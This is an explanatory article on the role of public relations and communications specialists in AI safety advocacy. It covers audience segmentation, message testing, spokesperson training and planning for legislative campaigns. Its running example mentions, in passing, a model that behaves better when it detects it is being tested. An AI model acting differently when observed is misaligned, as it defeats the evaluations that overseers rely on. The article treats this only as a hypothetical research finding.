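# Public relations expertise in AI safety strategy

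## What do communications specialists do, and why did AI safety long work without them?

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, policy groups, funders and campaigners who try to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Many of them worry chiefly about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Researchers built most of the movement's organisations, and for years they addressed one another, the staff of AI companies and a few officials. Many of these organisations now campaign in public. This change raises questions about the skills they need and about whether communications specialists, whose job is to reach audiences, should help set an organisation's goals or only find the words once researchers have set them.

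### Public relations and its neighbours

Public relations (PR) is the planned management of an organisation's dealings with the groups whose opinions or actions it depends on. Practitioners call these groups "publics". A safety institute's publics might include science reporters, donors, legislators' staff and engineers at AI companies.

The profession has had trouble agreeing on a more exact definition. In 2012 the Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) put three definitions to a public vote. Corbett (2012), in *A Modern Definition of Public Relations*, announced the winner, which received 671 of 1,447 votes: "a strategic communication process that builds mutually beneficial relationships between organizations and their publics." This is broad enough to cover much of diplomacy, so the list of tasks in PRSA's *What is public relations?* is more informative. It includes interpreting public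 opinion, advising management, running programmes that inform the public, and planning an organisation's efforts to change public policy.

Public relations overlaps with several other trades. Advertisers pay for space and control what appears in it. PR people depend more on earned media, meaning coverage that journalists or creators choose to give. They give up control of the content in the hope of gaining credibility, since audiences discount what they know somebody has paid for. Lobbyists speak directly to lawmakers or officials about particular legislation, and often have to sign a public register. Journalists may use a press officer's material, but they work for readers, while the press officer selects that material in an employer's interest. Community organisers recruit people and help them act together, so their influence depends on members taking part, whereas a PR campaign can succeed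 without recruiting anyone.

"Communications specialist" is a broad term for anyone whose work is reaching audiences, including publicists, campaign strategists, opinion researchers, press officers and advertisers. One person may do several of these jobs in a week.

### Three levels of involvement

A communications specialist's contribution depends on when the organisation calls them in. The textbook chapter *Public Relations Roles* lists four types of practitioner. A communication technician writes and produces material. An expert prescriber diagnoses a problem and prescribes a remedy. A communication facilitator carries information between the organisation and its publics, and a problem-solving facilitator works with other managers to define problems. Research on these roles found that the same person tends to fill the last three, while the technician's role is separate. According to Saylor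 Academy, a provider of open courses, technicians usually take no part in defining problems or solutions.

The evidence therefore supports dividing specialists into two groups, technicians and managers. AI safety needs a finer division, because many proposals would give a specialist authority over wording but not over aims. Suppose a research group has found that a widely used model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

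At the execution level, the specialist carries out decisions that others have made. For example, after researchers have decided to publish and settled what they want to say, a press officer writes the release, finds reporters who cover the subject, and prepares the lead author for interviews.

At the message level, the specialist shapes how the organisation presents its case without changing the finding or the purpose. The specialist may test several descriptions of the finding on samples of the audience and recommend one, or suggest that an engineer with no stake in the debate present the finding. This work includes framing, which means choosing which aspect of an issue to put first.

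At the strategy level, the specialist helps choose goals and audiences before anyone drafts a message. For example, they help decide whether a finding calls for a public campaign or a private briefing to the twelve people who write the testing rules, and whether the group should ask for compulsory testing or something larger. They also help work out who could agree to the request and what those people fear.

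The PR trade claims a role in strategy. The PRCA, an association of PR firms and practitioners, consulted its members in January 2026 and adopted a definition that calls PR a "strategic management discipline". Under its principles, practitioners advise leaders on what to say, how to say it, and "whether to speak at all". The IABC Handbook's *Communicator Roles*, from an association of business communicators, similarly argues that PR cannot work as a management function if the most senior communicator is only a technician. These claims call for some caution, because practitioners can charge more for advising a board than for writing press releases. The PRCA reports that nobody in its consultation disputed the strategic framing, but its own members could be expected to accept it. A few respondents did find too little about ethics in the draft, and one wanted it to recognise the practitioner's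 role in challenging leaders where necessary.

For most of its history, the AI safety movement had few people trained in communications, even at the execution level. A researcher with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on existential risk, interviewed 31 representatives of organisations in that field, most of them concerned mainly with AI. A minority had a defined audience and measurable aims for their communication. Many treated it as a by-product of their real work and left it to untrained staff with other duties. Asked whom they wanted to reach, many answered "reasonably intelligent, reasonably well-educated adults". That description is too broad to define an audience, and it suggests that nobody had asked the strategy-level questions. Lack of money was part of the reason, as several organisations wanted focus groups or surveys but could not pay for them. Some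 interviewees also said that colleagues disliked planned communication because they saw it as opposed to the search for truth.

### Why the field kept publicity at a distance

Some of the reasons for this reluctance were good. The most distinctive reason was a fear that warning the public about machines far more capable than humans would convince governments and investors that such machines were possible, and that some would then want to build them first. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article about the field's relations with the public, safety advocates wanted to work as quietly as possible to avoid setting off a race towards superintelligence. Their fear had some basis. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about existential risk to the *New York Times* best-seller list, but it also helped to motivate the founding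 of OpenAI.

The Bostrom case is weaker evidence for silence than it first appears. The people who later founded an AI company were in the wealthy, technical circle that safety advocates were already courting in private, so keeping the book from the general public would not have kept the idea from them. And once several companies were openly competing to build the most capable system, silence could no longer prevent a race and could at most avoid making it worse.

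Another reason was that some people concerned about safety had private access to the leaders of AI companies. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and many safety researchers took jobs there. People who could raise a concern privately with a chief executive had little need for a newspaper campaign, and starting one could have lost them that access. The same was true of access to government officials. Some policy organisations in Washington still prefer to present themselves as general think tanks and do not advertise their interest in catastrophic risk.

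Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, defends a version of this caution today. According to Transformer, he thinks the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the mild support most people already give to regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also expects that issues with more popular appeal, such as data centres or child safety, would push existential risk out of any resulting law. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that whichever constituencies organise will shape the result. Both may be right, since Leicht is warning against organising the public badly and McCoy against not organising at all.

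Another reason was the field's habits of argument. Much of the field grew up around LessWrong, a discussion site for people who try to reason more accurately, and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Writers there expect long posts in which the author states probabilities and lists objections. A slogan leaves out both. One LessWrong participant who had worked in communications argued that people who do not yet know which plan will succeed need to keep thinking together, and that overstatement damages their thinking. The participant recalled that the PR effective altruists had complained about exaggerated how well particular interventions worked, which undermined the comparisons between interventions that the movement existed to make. This is a strong argument against exaggeration, but a specialist can write a short, plain account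 of a finding without exaggerating.

### Salamon's case against "PR"

The best-known statement of the field's distrust of PR is *"PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not* (2021), by Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to LessWrong. Salamon argued that people who guard their honour, reputation or good name have a fixed standard and want others to know that they keep it, like the Lannisters in *Game of Thrones*, who make a point of always paying their debts. People who manage PR have no such standard. They try to predict which words might upset people, especially the media, and then to speak without upsetting them.

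Salamon thought that the second procedure predictably goes wrong because its target, other people's reactions, keeps changing. The speaker starts to fear imagined threats and says less and less. They also come to feel that only an outside consultant can tell them what is safe, whereas they can judge for themselves whether they have paid their debts. She recommended thinking in terms of reputation or honour whenever "PR" comes up, and seeing whether the matter becomes clearer.

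A reader with a postgraduate diploma in public relations objected that the UK's Chartered Institute of Public Relations defines PR as being about reputation, which is the result of what an organisation does, what it says and what others say about it. By that definition, Salamon was recommending PR under another name. The dispute is partly about a word, but there is also a substantive difference between an organisation that sets its standards before looking at how audiences react and one that derives its standards from those reactions.

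Other readers questioned honour as a remedy. It works as a guide only where the audience cares about it and judges fairly, and a group facing a hostile press cannot count on that. People have also used honour to justify a great deal of violence. Salamon conceded that attention to reputation would secure most, but not all, of what one might want from PR. She compared the concept of PR to a skilled and sleazy car salesman, whom a buyer may have to deal with while watching closely for any beliefs he slips in. Her post is best read as a prediction from experience, since it contains no worked case of PR thinking damaging an organisation. A later reviewer asked for such cases.

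Salamon was also warning only about the fear of giving offence, and avoiding offence is a small part of what communications specialists do. An opinion researcher might find, for example, that most people think "alignment" refers to car wheels, which is a problem of comprehension rather than offence. Her warning applies most to strategy, where fear of people's reactions could determine what an organisation is willing to say at all.

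Participants in a later LessWrong thread referred to her post. One reported that his brother had decided not to worry about AI because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder and the field's most prominent pessimist, struck him as alarmist and somewhat cultish. Another thought the obvious remedy was to hire PR people. A third disagreed, arguing that any statement alienates somebody, and that a concerted effort by prominent members never to say anything nasty would alienate people who had come for candour. He said LessWrong had no PR department and needed none, because a community with even some attachment to "radical" honesty could not live with one.

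Replies quickly found the weak point in this argument. The fact that every statement offends someone is a reason not to aim for perfect PR, but it doesn't settle whether a group should avoid its few most damaging mistakes. Honesty also doesn't require frankness, since a person can decline to say something without lying. The defender of the old ways answered that PR still puts a filter between what people believe and what they say. That is true, but editing does the same. He spoke for himself, not for the site, but the exchange shows why many in the field objected to PR. They saw a publicist as a threat to the one thing the community believed it did well.

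### What insiders later counted as mistakes

Some of the strongest doubts about this insularity came from inside the field. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. In these semi-structured interviews, he asked everyone roughly the same questions, including whether the AI safety community had made, or was making, any big mistakes.

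Nine respondents said the AI safety field relied too much on abstract theoretical argument. Eight thought it too insular, for different reasons, including its distance from academic research, its dismissal of people who work on AI's present harms, and jargon such as "p(doom)" (the probability of catastrophe). Six criticised its messaging. Three said it had underrated the public and government as routes to safety. Jamie Bernardi, one of the interviewees, attributed this neglect to a general mistrust of governments and a lack of faith that societies can solve coordination problems.

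Richard Ngo, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, argued that relying on private access could create distrust. He pointed out that outsiders see a group that raises large sums, seeks influence in companies and governments, and keeps information secret, and they cannot easily tell whether it wants safety or power. He thought the field would do better to earn legitimacy by explaining the risks openly, in terms the public can follow.

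The interviews show that by early 2024 some well-placed researchers saw the field's distance from outsiders as a fault, where an earlier generation had seen it as prudent. They do not show support for hiring publicists. The six critics of messaging disagreed about what was wrong with it. Four thought that some voices pushed views that were too extreme or strange, while David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thought the field too timid about plain phrases such as "AI might take over". The sample was also small. McLean chose the 17 interviewees partly for variety of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach, and all of them already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. None came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field and the subject of several of the complaints. The counts are also minimums,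 because some interviews did not cover every theme.

In 2025 an advocate at the Center for AI Policy, a US group that pressed for AI legislation, estimated that organisations working on AI governance in the United States had between three and four people in research for every one in advocacy. He sorted their staff by job title, using the organisations' websites and some information from LinkedIn. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as research, and government relations staff, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocacy. He divided managers and support staff between the two according to what their organisation did. The totals were 202.5 full-time equivalents in research and 55.75 in advocacy, or about 3.6 to 1.

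He also tried to allow for the advocacy that researchers do themselves. If every researcher spent a tenth of their time on it, at half the effectiveness of a full-time advocate, the ratio would be roughly 180 to 65, still close to 3 to 1. The count omitted technical safety research, organisations based in Britain, the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and the Center's own ten staff. Including Epoch AI and the Center, with all ten of the Center's staff counted as advocates, gives about 3.4 to 1, so the result does not depend on excluding them.

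Other limits matter more. He judged quickly who worked on AI governance, and he did not publish the list, partly because some of the organisations value discretion. He also had a stake in the answer, since his group was short of money and he wanted funders to move resources from research into advocacy. And his advocates include lobbyists, so the figure shows that the field employed few communications specialists, but not how many.

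A ratio alone also does not prove a shortage. He argued that governance research supports advocacy as surveyors support carpenters, and that nobody building houses hires three surveyors for each carpenter. Someone who thinks the field still lacks workable policies to advocate would want more research first.

### The turn to the public

The field had already begun to change by the time these criticisms appeared in print. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, let ordinary people use capable AI themselves. Yudkowsky argued for a worldwide halt in *TIME* that March, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year the majority leader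 of the US Senate opened a forum on AI by asking attendees to estimate the probability of doom. Advocates who had expected outsiders to laugh found that many listened, and MIRI, which had spent two decades largely on research and technical audiences, prioritized policy and communications over research.

Demand for communicators grew again in 2026, when the movement faced an organised opponent and an already angry public. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees funded by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. An NBC News poll found that voters' views of AI were, on balance, worse than their views of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The public was angrier about jobs, children and billionaires than about extinction. Transformer described new efforts to reach these people, including the Frame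 Fellowship, an eight-week programme for creators on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

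## What could they do that researchers mostly cannot?

Programmes that train video creators cover only the visible part of communications work. Before filming starts, a specialist may spend weeks finding out who the audience is, who it believes and what it could do to help. Few of these tasks need rare talent, but most researchers have never had to do them.

### Audience research and segmentation

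Audience research starts by finding out what people already think. Polls show how common a view is, while focus groups and long interviews show the reasons behind it and the words people use for it. The usual product is a segmentation, which divides the public by values or attitudes so that a campaign can address each group differently. *Increasing belief but issue fatigue*, an Australian study of attitudes to climate change, lists the strategic decisions that segmentation can inform, starting with which groups to target.

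The British charity Climate Outreach runs one of the most developed examples, Britain Talks Climate. According to its *What is Britain Talks Climate?*, the charity and its partners surveyed 10,385 British adults and held 12 focus groups and 35 in-depth interviews for the original 2020 study. For the 2025 edition, according to Climate Outreach's *Appendix*, they ran two new online surveys, of 2,030 and 5,733 people, and held focus groups with every segment.

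More in Common, the research organisation that designed the segments, sorts people by values and core beliefs without using demographic information. It does so because worry about climate change varies more between these segments than between age groups, according to Peet (2025) in *Your Britain Talks Climate & Nature questions answered*. The table draws on Climate Outreach's *The Seven British Segments*.

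| Segment | Share of population | Outlook | Whom they tend to trust on climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Activists | 12% | Left-wing, politically engaged, very worried about climate | Experts with specialist knowledge |
| Incrementalist Left | 21% | Community-minded, wary of radical change | Experienced people who speak plainly |
| Established Liberals | 9% | Comfortable, confident in institutions | Politicians and business people, more than other groups do |
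| Sceptical Scrollers | 10% | Younger, online, alienated from politics | Hard to win; they hold many traits against a speaker |
| Rooted Patriots | 20% | Proud of Britain, feel overlooked | People who know the subject and ordinary life |
| Traditional Conservatives | 8% | Respect authority, prefer gradual change | People without political or corporate ties, specialists, farmers |
| Dissenting Disruptors | 20% | Think the system is rigged, want radical change | People who know ordinary life, farmers |

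Only two of the seven segments, Progressive Activists and Established Liberals, are largely unchanged since 2020. More in Common redrew the rest after a pandemic, a cost-of-living crisis and a change of government, so anyone who relies on a segmentation has to keep paying to update it.

Users can place their own audience in the scheme. In August 2022 the student charity SOS-UK put Climate Outreach's 16 "golden questions" about values to holders of a student discount card, then fed the 1,655 responses into a calculator that showed how many students fell into each segment (*Students Talk Climate*). Other users go straight to the advice. Climate Outreach's *Talking about... net zero* (2025) offers a sample message about net zero, the policy of cutting greenhouse gas emissions until removals balance what remains, with two tips for adapting it to each group. It recommends talking about farming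 and the British way of life to Traditional Conservatives, and having ordinary people who have gained better jobs speak to Dissenting Disruptors. For every group, it advises against defending net zero with statistics and appeals to scientific authority, which goes against a researcher's instincts.

The evidence that all this changes opinion is much weaker than the research behind it. Peet reports that support for a council's net zero target rose from 50% to 64% when the question mentioned benefits such as cleaner air and warmer homes. That is a large difference, but it measures an immediate reaction to wording, without any opposing argument. It also isn't evidence for segmentation, because it doesn't compare tailored messages with a common one.

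Climate Outreach reports on its website more than 10,000 downloads of the original resources, briefings for most major parties before the 2024 general election, and workshops for senior staff at the energy ministry. People who make strategy evidently use the work, but this doesn't show that it changed public opinion or policy. Climate Outreach's *Britain Talks Climate & Nature 2025* (2025) reports that Britain's long cross-party consensus on climate has ended. The consensus might have ended sooner without the toolkit, but nobody has shown that.

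Experiments on tailored political messages have had mixed results. In work by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, messages matched to people's characteristics did up to 70% better than the single message that persuaded best across the whole population, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024). But MIT News reports that matching on several characteristics gained nothing over matching on one. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to each reader had no advantage over its best untailored message. Dividing the audience into a few broad groups may therefore provide most of the benefit of tailoring.

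Segmentation can also show which groups a message will put off. Martel-Morin and Lachapelle (2022), in *The Five Canadas of Climate Change*, tested arguments for a carbon price on 1,207 Canadians. Overall support for a higher price rose with two arguments, one promising to invest the revenue in solutions and the other stressing fairer competition for alternative energy. But when the researchers named a low price, the same arguments reduced support among people most engaged with climate change. An AI safety group could lose its own supporters in a similar way by advertising a modest bill.

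A climate communicator has proposed an equivalent of Climate Outreach for AI. The cheap version would put questions about AI to existing segments of the British public and build on the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes' survey of 3,513 UK residents, which covers attitudes to particular uses of AI. One reader of the proposal doubted that the general public was the right place to start and suggested policy staff and professional bodies instead. Research should settle questions like this before anyone builds a toolkit.

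### Choosing the messenger and the moment

Advice on who should deliver a message can change where an organisation spends its money and whether it appears in its own campaign. Only 7% of Rooted Patriots are more likely to trust someone who has been in a protest group. A protest group that needs their support might do better to find a local employer or nurse who shares its concern and let them speak publicly, while being open about its own role.

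Reach also depends on the messenger. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligent AI, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science series *SciShow* that the group sponsored drew 1.8 million. ControlAI had paid to reach audiences that those creators had spent years building. View counts don't measure how many viewers believed the videos or acted on them.

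Press officers do similar work with journalists. They know who covers a subject, what those reporters have written and when they need material. They produce contact lists, story pitches and a calendar of useful dates. They may offer an embargo, under which reporters see a paper early and agree to hold their stories until a set hour. Their advice can change when a group publishes, and occasionally whether it publishes. For example, a report on testing standards may get little notice in August but much more in the week a committee takes up the subject.

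Timing is easy to get wrong. On 31 March 2023, days after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum urged safety advocates to seek as much press coverage as possible. By the next day, April Fools' posts had buried the appeal. In a longer second post, the contributor pointed out that even the biggest news stories hold attention for a median of seven days, and argued that constant coverage mattered more than getting every detail right.

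A critic replied with the field's old worry about setting off a race. Both sides treated coverage only as something to increase or limit. A press officer would ask which audience mattered, since a story in a trade newsletter that legislative staff read could matter more than a minute on national television.

### Training the spokesperson

Media trainers run practice interviews, play back the recordings and write short answers to likely questions. They also help an organisation decide who should represent it and which subjects that person should decline to discuss.

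A former physicist who now works on messaging at ControlAI has given AI safety experts a version of this advice. He distinguishes between two public roles, the influencer and the professional. An influencer gathers an audience around a personality, so followers want the influencer's views on everything. A professional represents a field of expertise or an organisation, and people listen because of what the professional knows. He argues that researchers who warn about AI are professionals, but that many of them post like influencers.

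He imagines a political row over a species of worm. An AI expert who posts angrily about the worms annoys half of an audience that agreed about AI, and changes few minds about worms. The post also gives opponents an easy way to dismiss the expert later, and perhaps other people who work on AI risk. His rule of thumb is to avoid arguments that others in the movement could not repeat. A professional can also say that a question is outside their expertise, which a politician can rarely do.

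The ControlAI writer also gives a real example. At a public event with Senator Bernie Sanders, the Nobel laureate and AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton illustrated the power of persuasion by saying that a person could get others to invade the Capitol just by talking to them. Sanders paused for a long time and changed the subject. The writer thinks Sanders was protecting Hinton's value as an expert, though Sanders may simply have found the remark awkward.

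Readers raised two good objections. The first is that influencers now shape politics more than experts do, and that experts on climate and vaccines who kept to their subject did not win those arguments. The second is that audiences quickly guess the politics a speaker leaves out. Silence may not keep a movement out of party conflict anyway. One commenter noted that Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of Defense, had named effective altruism as an enemy about an hour before the comment.

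The British climate research gives the advice some support. High-quality experience of the subject makes a speaker more credible to 82% of Progressive Activists. It also does so for 59% of Rooted Patriots and 53% of Dissenting Disruptors, even though both groups have little trust in experts or institutions. But these two groups also want speakers who understand ordinary life, and an expert who sticks to their expertise may never show that.

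### Preparing for a crisis

A crisis plan lists the accusations and accidents an organisation can foresee, includes a draft response to each, and names the people who may approve and deliver it. Writing one is useful even if no crisis comes, because a group that cannot convincingly answer a predictable accusation has a reason to change what it is doing.

An obvious charge against AI safety groups is astroturfing, or presenting an organised or funded campaign as a spontaneous popular one. In July 2026 nearly 60 creators spent a month at a Berkeley bootcamp that MIRI helped to fund. When applications opened, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had attacked AI pessimism as a lifestyle paid for by "dark money". Yet Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that most participants and organisers shrugged when asked about astroturfing, and one agreed that the technical definition fitted. An organiser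 said a deliberately off-putting question on the application form was meant to show that the programme had no PR or human resources department. At one evening gathering people volunteered for waterboarding, which the organisers said they learned of only afterwards.

The organisers chose informality because they thought polished material would sound like every other AI safety campaign. The reporter also thought astroturfing was a lesser problem than the lack of a moral argument that would appeal to outsiders. But a crisis specialist could have kept the informality and still published a list of funders, prepared an honest answer about them and insisted on knowing what happened on the premises.

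### Planning back from a decision to an ask

People often complain that AI safety content collects views but never makes a political ask, which is a request for a specific action such as writing to a legislator or attending a hearing. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum made this complaint about both expensive and cheap productions. AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, directs viewers to newsletters, and an organiser of the Berkeley bootcamp hoped to beat advertising on "views per dollar".

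The field's measures of success reflect this priority. In *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch proposed ranking channels by viewer-minutes per dollar, adjusted for the quality of the audience and the fidelity and alignment of the message. The formula does not account for what viewers do next. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* criticizes this omission and compares two videos that directed viewers to a ControlAI tool for emailing representatives. The channel Siliconversations devoted an entire video to the request, which prompted more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and the animation channel Rational Animations drew 1.4 million views but, according to people involved, far fewer emails.

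The comparison is informal. The channels have different followers, and people who click on a video about emailing politicians are probably already somewhat willing to do it. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that asking viewers at length works better than putting a link under a video about something else.

The complaint does not apply to everyone. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* reports 8.9 million views for a film whose makers had expected 50,000 at most. An organisation that gives careers advice may reasonably want subscribers more than letters to Congress, and a video can take years to lead to a change of career. Some creators do pursue political ends. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that Frame fellows have built policy outreach tools and organised protests.

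An invented example shows what a planner would do differently. A state legislature is considering a bill to require independent audits of the most capable AI models, and a safety group pays for a video that gets 2 million views. If 4% of the views come from people in the state, 1% of those 80,000 viewers click the link, and 10% of the 800 who click write to a legislator, the video produces 80 letters. If the state senate has 40 districts and the writers are spread evenly, each senator receives two letters.

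A planner would begin with the senators. Suppose the bill is before a committee of nine and needs five votes. Three members support it, three oppose it and three are undecided. The video has produced about six letters to the undecided members. If it cost $60,000, the group has paid $750 for each letter overall and about $10,000 for each letter to an undecided senator.

The planner next has to learn what holds the three senators back. Perhaps one fears that audits will ruin small software firms, another doubts that anyone is qualified to carry them out, and the third faces a close election and listens to a local union. The planner then needs to reach a few hundred people whom these senators already take seriously, instead of millions of viewers. Suitable messengers would be the owner of a small software firm, an experienced auditor and a union official, none of whom needs an online following.

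The $60,000 might instead pay for a local organiser, a small poll in the three districts and travel for two engineers to testify. If the organiser reaches 500 people in each district through local associations and 4% of them write to their senator, each undecided senator receives 20 letters, ten times as many as the video produced.

The proposal itself may change. Exempting small firms could win the first senator's vote, but a researcher would have to check whether the exemption would also let a small company with a dangerous model escape the audit.

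These rates are guesses, and a better video would narrow the gap. If the 80,000 views in the state led to emails at the Siliconversations rate, senators would receive 2,000 emails, or 50 each. But a general audience would probably be less willing to write, and a legislator's staff may give less weight to a form email than to a letter from an employer they know. Wide publicity makes more sense before a bill exists, when the aim is to raise the issue's salience, meaning how high people rank it among important problems.

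Sometimes the plan may need no public campaign. *The bottleneck is political will not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about the risk. This is one advocate's guess, but if it is roughly right, some groups should arrange meetings with policymakers before they commission films.

### What each side already knows

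Researchers already have more of these skills than people usually assume. Social scientists can draw a sample and design a survey at least as well as most publicists. Policy researchers often know which committee will decide a question and what its members have said before, and researchers who teach have practice explaining things to beginners. Researchers can also learn to be spokespeople, as the physicist at ControlAI did within about a year.

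Researchers more often lack contacts among journalists, experience with hostile interviews and the habit of cutting their writing. One Effective Altruism Forum reader counted nine emails about AI safety in a week, averaging 2,699 words each.

Public relations specialists also have gaps. Most cannot judge a technical claim, so they may not see how "the model behaves better when it detects a test" differs from "the model is plotting against its makers". They will rarely know whether a proposed audit would catch anything. They can also misjudge what persuades people unlike themselves. Stafford suggests in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that staff on Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, who were young, cosmopolitan and progressive, mistook what worked on them for what would work on swing voters. Safety researchers who write for one another make a similar mistake.

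An organiser of AI safety events argued on LessWrong that even professional marketing departments at large brands often chase view counts, because sales are hard to trace to a particular advertisement and high numbers please their managers. Someone recruited from such a department and asked only to get more attention will probably do that, but a safety group that wants votes for an audit bill needs someone with experience of legislative campaigns. The group also has to tell that person which bill it wants and what the audits must be able to detect.

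## Which messages about AI risk work, and can specialists predict it?

Once a group knows whose decision it wants to change, it still has to choose what to say. Groups usually do this through message testing, which means showing different messages to samples of an audience and measuring the response before using them widely. Several groups have tested messages about AI risk since 2024, and extinction ranked last among six themes in one of these tests. Taken at face value, that result suggests that extinction, the AI safety movement's central worry, is its weakest public argument.

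### The Seismic study

The ranking comes from Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues' *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). The authors work for the Seismic Foundation (a communications group concerned with AI), Blue State (a campaign agency) and the Centre for Future Generations (a European think tank). They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

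They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each theme. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
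| Children | High, with little difference between the three wordings | People aged 65 and over, women; second choice of people without children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Below average | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Below average, largely because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24; last or second-last in most groups |

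In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Their detailed results are less uniform, since the theme ranked fourth among the youngest adults and fifth among some other groups.

The theme of a message mattered more than the technique. Messages about jobs and children did well however they were framed, and did best when they warned of a risk instead of appealing to consensus or telling a story. But in focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message about jobs could therefore outperform other messages and still produce few letters to legislators.

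The authors also recommend particular audiences, drawn from a separate survey that the Seismic Foundation ran in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between two opposed statements on each of 15 sliders. The analysts used principal component analysis, which combines answers that tend to go together into a smaller number of scales. The first three scales captured 49% of the variation in the answers. The analysts then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a set of overlapping clusters and estimates the probability that each person belongs to each one. They chose 20 clusters using a criterion that balances fit to the data against model complexity, and assigned each respondent to the most probable cluster.

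In five of the 20 segments, people were highly likely to take civic action and were either very concerned about AI or had jobs that seemed exposed to it. The paper concentrates on two of these segments. Tech-Positive Urbanites, an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are educated, politically active and keen users of AI, and they worry about their own jobs, which are mostly white-collar. World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million, are somewhat older and more affluent. They feel fairly secure at work but worry about future generations, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

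In the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, founder Sander Volten concluded that public concern about AI was about to enter the mainstream. The survey only partly supports this forecast, because respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among important problems. The advice about segments also goes further than the message test, because Trippenbach and colleagues report responses to the 18 messages by age, sex, parenthood and vote, but not by segment. World Guardians already see AI in warfare and politics as adding to other existential risks, so they might like the extinction messages more than the average American did.

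### What the scores can and cannot show

The ranking uses maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People who rate messages one at a time often give nearly all of them high marks, which makes the messages hard to rank. MaxDiff avoids this by making people choose between messages.

The arithmetic is simple. With 1,063 respondents, 15 questions each and four messages per question, the survey produced 63,780 showings. Divided among 18 messages, that is about 3,543 showings each. The simplest score for a message is:

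score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

If people picked a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, it would score (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,543, or about 0.17. Scores range from −1 (always picked as worst) to 1 (always picked as best), and 0 means people picked the message as best and worst equally often.

Each question yields one best pick and one worst pick, so the survey yields 15,945 of each. When every message appears equally often, the 18 scores must add up to zero. Some scores would therefore be positive and others negative whether all 18 messages were excellent or all were useless. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would lead 10. Both would be very effective, but if most respondents sensed the difference, the extinction message could score far lower. The results support the claim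 that Americans found these extinction messages less compelling than the alternatives, but not the study's stronger conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

Three wordings are also a small sample for a whole theme. A single message, in which someone describes AI as a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, pulled the mental health average down sharply. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Readers who saw only the overall average might conclude that the public did not care about mental health. Different extinction messages might also have done better or worse, and the paper calls for tests of more wordings.

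The order also depends on what else is on the list. Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes research on reasoning and decisions, asked people about 16 concerns, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. None of those three was a theme in the Seismic test. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey, similar shares worried about AI's effect on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%). People can worry about all of these things and still prefer to hear about some of them.

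Another difficulty is that people who are asked what would persuade them may not know. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants first rated many short messages and found several more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then showed four messages to separate groups and measured people's intentions to follow public health guidelines. All four did better than no message, but across three studies none consistently did better than a standard public health message, so choosing messages by their ratings brought no reliable gain. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes earlier research with a similar pattern, in which liking a message and being persuaded by it often go together, but making a message more likeable need not change anyone's attitude.

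### Tests that measured a change

To learn whether a message changes minds, researchers need to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not. They should choose at random who sees it, because people who seek out warnings about AI differ from those who avoid them.

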